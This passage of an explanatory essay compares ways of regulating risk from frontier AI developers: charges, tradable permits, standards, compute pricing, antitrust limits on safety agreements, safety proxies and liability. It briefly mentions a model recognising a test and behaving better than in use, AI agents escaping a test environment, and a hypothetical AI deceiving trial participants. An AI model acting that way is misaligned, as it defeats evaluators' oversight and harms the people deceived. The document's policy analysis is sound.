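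A regulator that knew the new loss could raise the charge to 38, or to 44 in the second case, and get its 30 units back. But the value of leading is among the hardest costs for an outsider to estimate, and it can jump after a breakthrough. Such a jump affects every developer at once, so the surprises don't cancel out across developers. If the harm rises steeply with the remaining risk, this strengthens the case for fixing the amount instead of the price. A fixed amount still needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of leading, or a developer may choose to pay the fine and carry on, as it would with a price.

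Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people respond to a private penalty for speed. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each round that followed.

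The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, but risked losing all earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen it every time, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

| Maximum risk of losing everything | Average share of Unsafe choices, from round two |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

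The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is only narrowly statistically significant in the sample behind these averages. (One figure caption reverses the direction of the difference, contradicting the averages.) The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of participants in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment.

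The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their main predictions had failed. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the preregistered analysis, the same link fell slightly short of statistical significance. Players who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later, though this link weakened when the researchers controlled for more of the race's history.

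The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only in a version of the analysis that controlled for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have been safer without one.

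The failed prediction about the penalty is perhaps the more useful result for a regulator. Raising the maximum penalty by half made no detectable difference to how often people took the risk. That fits the worry that developers will pay the penalty and keep racing. But the experiment is weak evidence on this question, because it was a 20-minute game played for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player.

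### Charging for compute instead of risk

Compute is easier to observe than risk, so a government might try to slow the race by making compute more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how this would affect safety in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

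In their notation, a developer that spends Xₚ on performance reaches performance p = BXₚ^β. If it spends Xₛ on safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, respectively (A is not the developer in the example). The exponent θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by the same factor, s is multiplied by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. When compute gets more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes, so safety improves only if α − θβ is negative, which requires θ to be above α/β.

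Suppose α and β are both ½ and a higher price for compute leads developers to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19%. If θ is 0.5, they get worse by about 16%. A charge on compute therefore helps only where danger outpaces safety research as systems grow. A charge on remaining risk does not have this limitation, because it never makes safety work itself more expensive.

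Cheaper compute for one developer can also either raise or lower safety. A very large subsidy leaves its rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety and still win. A small subsidy may push the others to take more risks to keep up, which is why helping a developer that is slightly more careful than its rivals often lowers safety. The result for very large subsidies assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the favoured developer might keep pursuing it.

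Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they calculated equilibria for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. Their results are therefore patterns observed in the model, not theorems. In a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that just changing the price of compute is not especially promising. He expects a compute discount for developers that pass a safety audit to work much better. The discount would reward safety directly, and developers that earned it would lose less ground to their rivals.

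### Safety effort that pays for more speed

A rule can increase safety work but reduce risk less than the regulator expects. When safety research makes a model less dangerous, slowing down prevents less harm, so developers have a reason to speed up. Drivers might similarly drive faster on a road with better barriers.

Gan calculates the effect by requiring all three developers to spend a larger share of compute on safety while letting them choose how much to spend on capability research.

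| Share of compute for safety | Share for capability research in the race | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance of catastrophe under the best common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers must devote 25% of their compute to safety, they put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. This partly offsets the requirement's benefit, but the requirement still lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 21 percentage points. A common limit on capability research lowers it far more, even when only 5% of compute goes to safety.

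In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions about customers and the prize, but an offset arises whenever developers balance speed against danger and a rule controls only one of the two.

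Gan applies this result to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can reduce risk through better safety work, but it leaves each developer's reward for going faster essentially unchanged.

A standard that required developers to remove 10 units of risk would not have this weakness, because a developer that offset its safety gains by racing faster would no longer meet it. The problem arises when the regulator can't measure the remaining risk and so prescribes an input instead, such as a share of compute.

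### When a weak minimum lowers safety

Offsetting reduces the benefit of a rule, but a minimum standard can also leave the final product less safe than no standard would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen when one company makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use.

The model maker first builds in some safety, and the specialist then adds more. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, they share revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

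Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The model maker can add no safety and still be sure the product will comply, because the specialist would rather do all the work than leave the market. The specialist adds the full 0.49 and makes a profit of only about 0.005. The model maker's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

With an even weaker minimum of 0.38, the model maker again does nothing and safety falls further, to 0.38. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the model maker earns more by contributing as before. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety, because the product must be at least as safe as it would have been without regulation.

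Safety minimums that bind both companies can solve the problem. If the model maker must reach 0.5 before it hands over the model and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this agreement from the start, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Laufer and colleagues show that whenever revenue is divided in fixed proportions and each company gets a share, a suitable pair of minimums benefits both. Under the same conditions, some weak minimum on the specialist alone backfires.

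The result does not carry over directly to rival frontier developers. The model maker and the specialist work on the same product, so one can leave safety work for the other, whereas A can't count on C to make A's model safe. The backfiring result is more relevant to a government that regulates the uses of AI but not the underlying models. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois instead place duties on frontier developers. A low minimum standard for these developers may still achieve very little, but this theoretical model gives no reason to think it would make their AI models less safe.

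## Market power among a few large developers

The least-cost results for charges and permits assume that no developer can influence a price. In the three-developer example, A has 8 permits to sell and B and C together want 8, so A could raise the price by selling fewer. Large developers also influence what users pay for AI services, which changes the effect of a charge on risk.

### When a charge cuts output that is already too low

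A company without competitors keeps its price high by selling less than it could profitably supply. A charge on risk raises its costs, so it sells even less. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a charge equal to the harm can therefore leave society worse off than no charge.

Suppose A is the only seller of an AI service. If it sells q units, the price is 60 − q. Each unit costs A 20 to supply and adds one unit of risk, which causes outsiders 10 in harm. Removing s units of risk costs s²/2, as before. If the regulator charges t for each remaining unit of risk, A removes t units of risk through safety work and sells 20 − t/2 units of the service.

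| Rule | Units sold | Risk removed by safety work | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Charge of 4 | 18 | 4 | 410 |
| Charge of 10, the full harm | 15 | 10 | 387.5 |
| Required safety effort of 10, no charge | 20 | 10 | 450 |

The gain to society is the value of the service to users, minus the costs of supply, safety work and the remaining harm. A charge of 10 leads A to do the right amount of safety work, but society loses more from the lost sales than it gains from the safety work.

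A. H. Barnett derived the best charge for a monopolist in 1980. Let D be the harm from one more unit of risk, and let m be A's markup, the price minus its marginal cost of supply including the charge. Suppose a slightly higher charge removes one unit of risk, and that output falls by k units in the process. Society gains D − t, the harm avoided minus what A gives up to avoid it, and loses m on each unit of output that A no longer sells. The best charge balances the two:

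D − t = km, so t = D − km.

In the example, k is 1/3 because one-third of any reduction in risk comes from lower sales and two-thirds from safety work. At a charge of 4, A sells at 42 and its marginal cost is 24, so m is 18 and the formula gives a charge of 10 − 18/3 = 4. If A could reduce risk only by selling less, k would be 1 and the best charge would be negative, meaning the regulator would have to subsidise A.

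Requiring 10 units of safety effort works better than any charge here because the requirement doesn't make each sale more expensive. That holds for work such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which costs about the same however many people use the model. It holds less well for monitoring users, which costs more as use grows.

With several sellers, a developer's markup usually grows with its sales, so developers of different sizes would need different charges, and the largest might well need the lowest. The regulator would have to know every developer's markup, and unequal charges would no longer divide safety effort among developers at the lowest total compliance cost. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys the theory for markets ranging from monopoly to competition with free entry. Market structure can even reverse Barnett's correction.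 According to *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, the best charge may exceed the harm if companies can enter freely, because too many may enter, each with its own fixed costs. A licence fee combined with a lower charge can then do better than the high charge alone.

In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) estimated the size of Buchanan's problem in the American cement industry. Cement is expensive to transport, so few plants compete in any one region. In their simulations, policies that charged plants for the full harm from carbon dioxide made society worse off, partly because of market power and partly because imports from unregulated foreign plants replaced some domestic cement. Policies designed to offset these two effects, for example with production subsidies, brought gains when the harm from carbon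 was high.

Frontier developers could have the same problem even if they lose money overall, because most of the cost of training a model is fixed and the markup on each sale can still be large. But the correction is small if the harm is large compared with the markup, so a regulator worried about a catastrophe costing $72 billion has little reason to lower its charge to offset A's excessive prices.

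### Selling fewer permits at a higher price

Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a permit market in which one company knows that it influences the price and the others take the price as given. Suppose A is that company and each developer starts with 10 permits. If A sells x of them, B and C must remove 20 − x units between them. At a price of p they remove p/2 + p/6 = 2p/3 units, so

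p = 30 − 1.5x.

If A sells x permits, it removes 10 + x units itself. Selling another permit lowers the price of all the permits it sells, so its revenue rises by 30 − 3x, while its safety costs rise by 10 + x. These increases are equal at x = 5.

A therefore sells 5 permits instead of 8, and the price is 22.5 instead of 18. A removes 15 units, B removes 11.25 and C removes 3.75, at a total cost of 281.25. That is 4% above the least cost of 270 and far below the uniform standard's 450. Permit sales cover all of A's safety costs, so its net cost falls from 18 to zero. C's net cost rises from 153 to 183, still much less than the 300 it would pay under the uniform standard.

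The initial allocation of permits now affects the total cost as well as each developer's share of it. If A started with 2 permits, the number it needs in the least-cost allocation, it would not trade and the total would be 270. If A started with all 30, the price would be 33.75 and the total about 408, which wastes more than three-quarters of the possible saving. A regulator could avoid this waste by giving each developer the number of permits it will need, but only if the regulator already knew the developers' costs. The regulator can more easily limit how many permits one company may hold, as the rules in Surat did.

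Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that saving permits for later makes a large seller more powerful and a large buyer less so. In one of his examples, the market consists of a large company and a group of small ones with the same total emissions. If the large company owns the whole initial stock of permits, it raises the opening price by 55% and total costs by 28%. If it owns none, its attempts to push the price down raise total costs by only 7%, because the small companies know that permits will become more valuable and hold out for a better price.

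With only three to six frontier developers, all of them might try to influence the permit price. Sellers would then ask for more than their permits are worth to them and buyers would offer less, so fewer permits would be traded. Theory predicts little beyond that. Montero notes that if companies can choose their bids freely, there are probably many equilibria, including the competitive outcome. In practice, a market in water pollution rights on the Fox River in Wisconsin recorded a single trade in the 1980s, although the expected savings were large.

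The savings can still be large with few participants. Montero simulated five polluters on the Bío-Bío River in Chile and found that a uniform limit would cost them $11.7 million a year. The least-cost allocation would require only $3.8 million in pollution control, and the regulator could reach it with an auction that refunds part of each payment to encourage honest bids.

In the American sulphur dioxide market, four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995–99, but two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that the companies manipulated prices. Total emissions over time were close to what a competitive market would have produced, and the four companies bought many permits from 2000 onward, which doesn't fit a strategy of hoarding permits to sell at high prices. Neither study tested for manipulation directly by comparing permit prices with marginal costs.

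### Withholding permits from a rival

A does more damage if it withholds permits to drive out a competitor, a possibility Misiolek and Elder raised in 1989. Suppose C earns 200 a year before paying for safety, and loses its permits if it closes. When A sells 5 permits, C's bill is 183 and it stays in business. If A sells only 3, the price rises to 25.5 and C's bill to 201, so C makes a loss. Withholding the permits costs A only 8 a year. A profits if C's customers are worth more to it than this cost plus the income it loses once C no longer buys permits.

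The higher compliance cost is a small part of the damage, because users also lose a competitor, which lets A raise its prices. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik, 2001) showed that a dominant company may even keep permits it doesn't need when some of the other companies break the rules. The unused permits reduce total risk, but developers spend more on safety than the regulator intended.

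Montero doubts that this kind of exclusion would be easy to detect. A dominant company that raises its product price sells less of the product, so it needs fewer permits and has more of them to sell. In his numerical example, this offsets the incentive to withhold permits, and the company trades exactly as many permits as it would if it behaved competitively in the product market. A regulator therefore couldn't conclude from heavy permit buying alone that a company was trying to exclude rivals.

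In the best-documented case of manipulation, Kolstad and Wolak found that Californian electricity generators used high prices for nitrogen oxide permits in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids in the electricity market. The generators could do this without being large permit traders, as long as permit prices varied widely and they expected a regulator to ask about their costs.

### How a uniform standard can protect established companies

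A uniform standard can favour established companies even though it creates no permits for them to hoard. A $5 million audit costs 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A fixed cost like this discourages new companies from entering and may force small ones out, though it doesn't directly change what existing companies charge.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more. Suppose A and C are the only sellers of a service, the price is again 60 minus total sales, and each seller's cost is 15 per unit. Each sells 15 units at a price of 30 and makes a profit of 225. A new safety rule then adds 1 to A's cost per unit and 8 to C's. The price rises to 33, A's profit rises to 289, and C's falls to 100. In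 this market, A gains whenever the rule raises C's unit cost by more than twice as much as A's.

The same motive could affect A's choice between policies in the three-developer example. A pays 50 under the uniform standard and 18 in a competitive permit market with free permits. But C pays 250 more than A under the standard and only 135 more under permits. If A expects the larger gap to win it enough of C's customers, it may prefer the standard despite paying 32 more.

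Privacy law provides some empirical evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites after the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

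In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), Stephen Ryan estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made it much more expensive to open a new American cement plant, and that the resulting loss to the cement market was between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have missed this loss. It would also have shown existing producers losing from the amendments, when they actually gained because the barrier to entry was higher.

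### Whether large AI companies want rules that hold back rivals

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are raising their rivals' costs in this way. After Amodei urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down together, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with Sacks, argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of audits but a startup can't. It adds that Amodei's essay omits product liability, a cost that would grow with what Anthropic's products do. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* makes a similar argument about evaluators working inside companies. It also objects that the proposals don't address the engineering failures that let OpenAI's agents escape a test environment in July.

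The critics also distrust the likely evaluators. Sacks describes METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the same complaint about the AI safety movement as a whole. These are hostile opinion pieces, and a financial tie doesn't prove an evaluation is biased. But an evaluator whose report could delay a competitor's model would have power over the market, so its independence matters even if everyone involved is sincere.

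Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial advantage. Townhall estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and considers Meta the competitor most exposed to regulation.

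Supporters of regulation can reply that the proposed rules exempt smaller companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes several tiers in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether the framework is adequate.

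This largely answers the complaint about startups, but not Tech Trenches' objection that companies approaching the frontier might stay below a threshold to avoid the extra cost. The newsletter also raises the possibility of a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations were licensed as assessors, a developer could wait months for approval, and the delay would do more harm to a company with little cash. The bill would require the government to review the assessor market every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry.

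An exemption based on size doesn't help Meta, which made over $60 billion in profit last year, according to Townhall, and can afford audits. A rule that requires control after release would be a greater difficulty. Developers of open-weight models would find it very hard to meet because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Such a rule would help closed competitors, but it might also be justified because open weights are harder to control. The benefit to competitors doesn't settle whether the extra risk is large enough to justify the rule.

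The charge of self-interest also fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. The cost of audits and resident evaluators is partly fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller companies that have to comply, but the proposed waiting period would hurt the leader most. Anthropic's decision to delay its own next model is some evidence of sincerity, but it can't refute the charge by itself, because a company that raises its rivals' costs may accept some of its own.

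Excluding the companies from the discussion also has a drawback, since they hold much of the information a regulator needs. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes both positions. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project says AI companies should be subject to regulation rather than write it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replies that governments often don't know what questions to ask.

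### When rivals agree to be safe

If two developers agree to slow down, they may reduce risk and raise their prices at the same time. Before the safety rule, A and C sold 30 units in total. If each unit again brings one unit of risk, an agreement to sell only 22.5 units reduces risk by 7.5 and raises the price from 30 to 37.5. Their joint profit increases from 450 to 506, while users lose about 197. The agreement benefits society only if each unit of risk does more than 18.75 of harm.

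A court would find it hard to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. In Lawfare's view, an agreement between laboratories to pause development is a hard case.

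According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, an agreement among competitors not to produce certain products is usually illegal outright, but the Supreme Court has suggested that some professional standards deserve a more lenient test. Even then, the companies would need to show that the agreement benefits competition, which is different from showing that it prevents a catastrophe.

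*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that antitrust uncertainty may already be limiting cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis that suggests antitrust concerns may prevent similar work on unreleased systems. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That conditional offer is of little use if the companies can't lawfully agree to it.

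American companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the institute wants that guidance to cover AI safety. The laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it only to companies that regularly release capable open-weight models which have passed an independent risk evaluation. Rivals and users would then get access to those models in return for the exemption, though society would have to accept whatever extra risk the models bring.

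A government standard avoids most of this problem because developers don't have to agree with one another on how much safety to supply. A permit market is riskier, since developers that negotiate trades directly would learn about each other's costs and plans. The regulator could reduce that risk by running anonymous auctions, but anonymity would offer little protection with only three participants.

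### Where competition already rewards safety

Agreements between rivals carry a further danger, because competition sometimes makes companies safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults a customer, the business is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the businesses can collect more data to train the model to behave safely.

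A business that uses x units of safety data has a cost per unit of output of

a + b/x^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. If data costs λ per unit and a cost reduction of 1 is worth A to the business (A is not the developer here), the business wants

x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

It counts the supplier's contribution, adjusted for how well that data suits its own use, and collects the rest itself.

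Competition raises A because a business with lower accident costs takes customers from its rivals. That gain disappears when the businesses maximise their joint profit. If three businesses sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β is 1, each invests about 53% more than would maximise their joint profit. An agreement among them on how much to invest could therefore reduce safety.

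The supplier tends to invest too little in safety because it must bargain for its fees and receives only part of the benefit. When the businesses make up the difference, as they often do, total safety is no lower, but it costs more because each business repeats work that the supplier could have done once for all of them.

A minimum standard for either the supplier or the businesses never reduces safety in this model. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum for the specialist could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A minimum below what the businesses already do has no effect, while a very strict one may lead them to give up AI or drive the supplier out of the market. Moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the businesses to the supplier changes only the fees, because the supplier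 passes the cost on.

An extension lets production and accident costs differ between businesses. Businesses with lower production costs sell more, so they gain more from a given improvement in safety and invest more in it. Businesses with costlier accidents also invest more. But every business pays the same price for safety data, and no business's costs are private, so the extension doesn't cover the regulator's problem with A, B and C. If the price of data differed, the formula would imply that a business facing six times the price buys about 41% as much data when β is 1. A uniform minimum between those two amounts would then bind only the business facing the higher price.

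Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. In the model, the market rewards safety because accidents cost the businesses money and customers can go elsewhere. Neither incentive would do much to prevent a rare catastrophe that mostly harms outsiders.

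## Measuring safety and enforcing the rule

In the three-developer example, the regulator can see how many units of risk each developer removes. The meters in Surat's chimneys measured soot, but nothing comparable exists for AI risk, so the regulator would need a *proxy*, something it can observe that tends to rise and fall with risk.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts AI with carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to climate risk wherever it comes from, so a government can tax it by the ton. Nobody can say how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the chance of catastrophe, which makes a tax on AI risk hard to design.

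### What a regulator could count

Compute is the easiest proxy to check, because chips and electricity are hard to hide, and it broadly tracks capability. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed charge per operation would become less adequate to the danger every year. A developer could also lower its bill by training a small model to imitate a large one. And the charge would make testing models for hidden dangers more expensive.

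In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability more directly. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models better, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower values indicating better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

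A model with low perplexity is capable but may not be safe. Developers also train on different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage. A developer close to the limit could stop the first stage just short of it and use the remaining compute for later stages. Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

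An outsider can easily count the days of a wait only if they know when it began. Lifland's estimates also suggest that a long interruption can remove less risk than a short one. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability research. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches finds no commitment in the essay to log which jobs used the new model.

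Evaluation scores measure danger more directly because they are based on what a model does, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. But a developer that pays according to the score has reason to train its models for the test, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. The developer can also find few dangerous abilities by putting little effort into looking for them. Outside auditors can catch some of these problems if they have enough access.

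Of the items on the list, only incidents are actual harm. But the developer is often the first to learn of an incident, so charging it for reported incidents partly penalizes reporting. Catastrophes are also too rare for a count of them to show how safe a developer is. A developer with a 1% chance of causing one each year has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one, and at 3% a year, the chance is still 74%.

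### What a bad proxy does to a price

Suppose the regulator relies on a safety score, and B finds a way to raise its score without making its models safer. B then does no safety work but appears to have removed all 20 of its units.

Under a uniform standard, A and C still remove 10 units each, so the total actually removed is 20 units instead of 30. Under permits, B needs none of its 10 permits and sells them all. A and C have to remove only 10 units between them, and the permit price drops to about 8.6. B's false score causes twice the shortfall under permits because each permit B sells lets another developer leave a unit of risk in place.

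A charge of 18 works better than the permits at first, because A and C still remove 18 and 3 units whatever B claims. But the apparent total is 41 units, 11 more than the regulator wanted. If the regulator lowers the charge until the score falls to 30, it reaches the same bad outcome as with the permits.

A developer facing a price also gains from every increase in its score, whereas one that has met a standard gains nothing by inflating its score further. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest of it. For an AI developer, the rest includes looking for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

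Enforcing a rule that prescribes a practice doesn't require the score. An inspector can see whether a developer keeps its models on an isolated cluster. If that practice removes 10 units of risk at each company, the rule actually reduces risk by the full 30 units, though at a high cost of 450.

The advantage comes from the visible practice, not from uniformity. Suppose the standard uses the same score as the permits, and all three developers can fake g units at a cost of 3g². To show 10 units each under the standard, A actually removes 8.6 units, B removes 7.5 and C removes 5. The real total is 21.1 units, and the developers spend 268. Under permits, the real total is 23.1 units and the developers spend 208, because trading shifts work to A, for which safety is cheap compared with faking. A flawed score does the most damage to a permit market when some developers can fool it much more easily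 than others, because those developers become the sellers.

Random errors in measuring safety do less harm under a price than under a standard. If a developer's score is too high as often as it is too low, its charges are right on average. Under a standard, a developer near the pass mark may pass or fail by luck.

The prescribed practice can itself be a poor proxy for safety. For example, a long pause might barely delay the danger. Weil points out that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a regulator has no complete list of practices to prescribe. Prescribing practices works well for spreading established methods, but it gives developers little reason to look for better ones.

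### Charging for harm after it happens

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its models cause, even if it was careful. The price of a unit of risk is the extra chance of harm multiplied by the damages. Courts have to assess only harm that has occurred. Each developer weighs the expected damages against its own compliance cost without disclosing that cost.

Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified two considerations that generally favour liability: companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, and courts incur costs mainly when harm occurs, whereas regulators must supervise everyone. Two others favour regulation: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may escape a lawsuit. In a companion paper the same year, he showed that using both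 is generally better than using either alone.

Suppose each unit of risk that a developer leaves in place adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $18 billion of harm. The expected harm is $18 million per unit, so full liability gives the same incentive as the charge of 18. But if C has assets of only $6 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its effective price is 6. C removes 1 unit instead of 3, while A and B, if they can pay in full, still remove 18 and 9. Liability therefore sets a uniform price only if every developer can pay the damages in full. Requiring each developer to remove at least 3 units would correct C's shortfall without affecting A or B, but a regulator that doesn't know C's costs could only guess at that number.

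Real developers have more money, but the possible damages are also larger. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on its share prospectus. It then raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Together these sums equal 1.3% of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, by an estimate Friedman cites in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, which was expected to exceed $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But $1 trillion is only about 6% of the damage, and victims would have to compete with suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion for compute.

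Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for such catastrophes before they happen, by awarding punitive damages in near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

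This sum makes the developer bear the whole expected harm only if the deployment is certain to lead to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil acknowledges that liability works badly if warning shots are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to grant awards far above the actual harm. The award in his example is 200 times the actual harm. He thinks legislation could change these rules.

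Someone still has to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that regulators would have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, since a jury at least knows how one system failed. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for more capable models, so that they start paying as soon as they deploy a dangerous one, though an insurer would need the same estimate.

Friedman suggests making frontier developers jointly liable, so that if one causes more damage than it can pay for, the others cover the excess. Suppose A, B and C have $6 billion each. Together they can pay the full $18 billion. If C fails, it still loses only its own $6 billion, so its own incentive hasn't changed, but A and B now lose $6 billion each as well. Between them, they would therefore pay C up to $12 million for each further unit of risk it removes. With its own $6 million, C then has $18 million at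 stake per unit and removes 3 units.

But A and B must be able to observe C's risk and agree on a payment with C, which is difficult between rivals and may raise antitrust questions. Friedman would set each company's share of the excess according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as compute and revenue. A developer that made its models safer without using less compute or earning less would not reduce its share, so this scheme also needs a good proxy for risk. Developers are already exposed to some of the risk from one another's models. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

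Liability also misses some harms entirely. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model, and a rival that learns from it speeds up, takes less care and causes an accident. No court would hold the first company responsible, even though the race makes this kind of harm likely.

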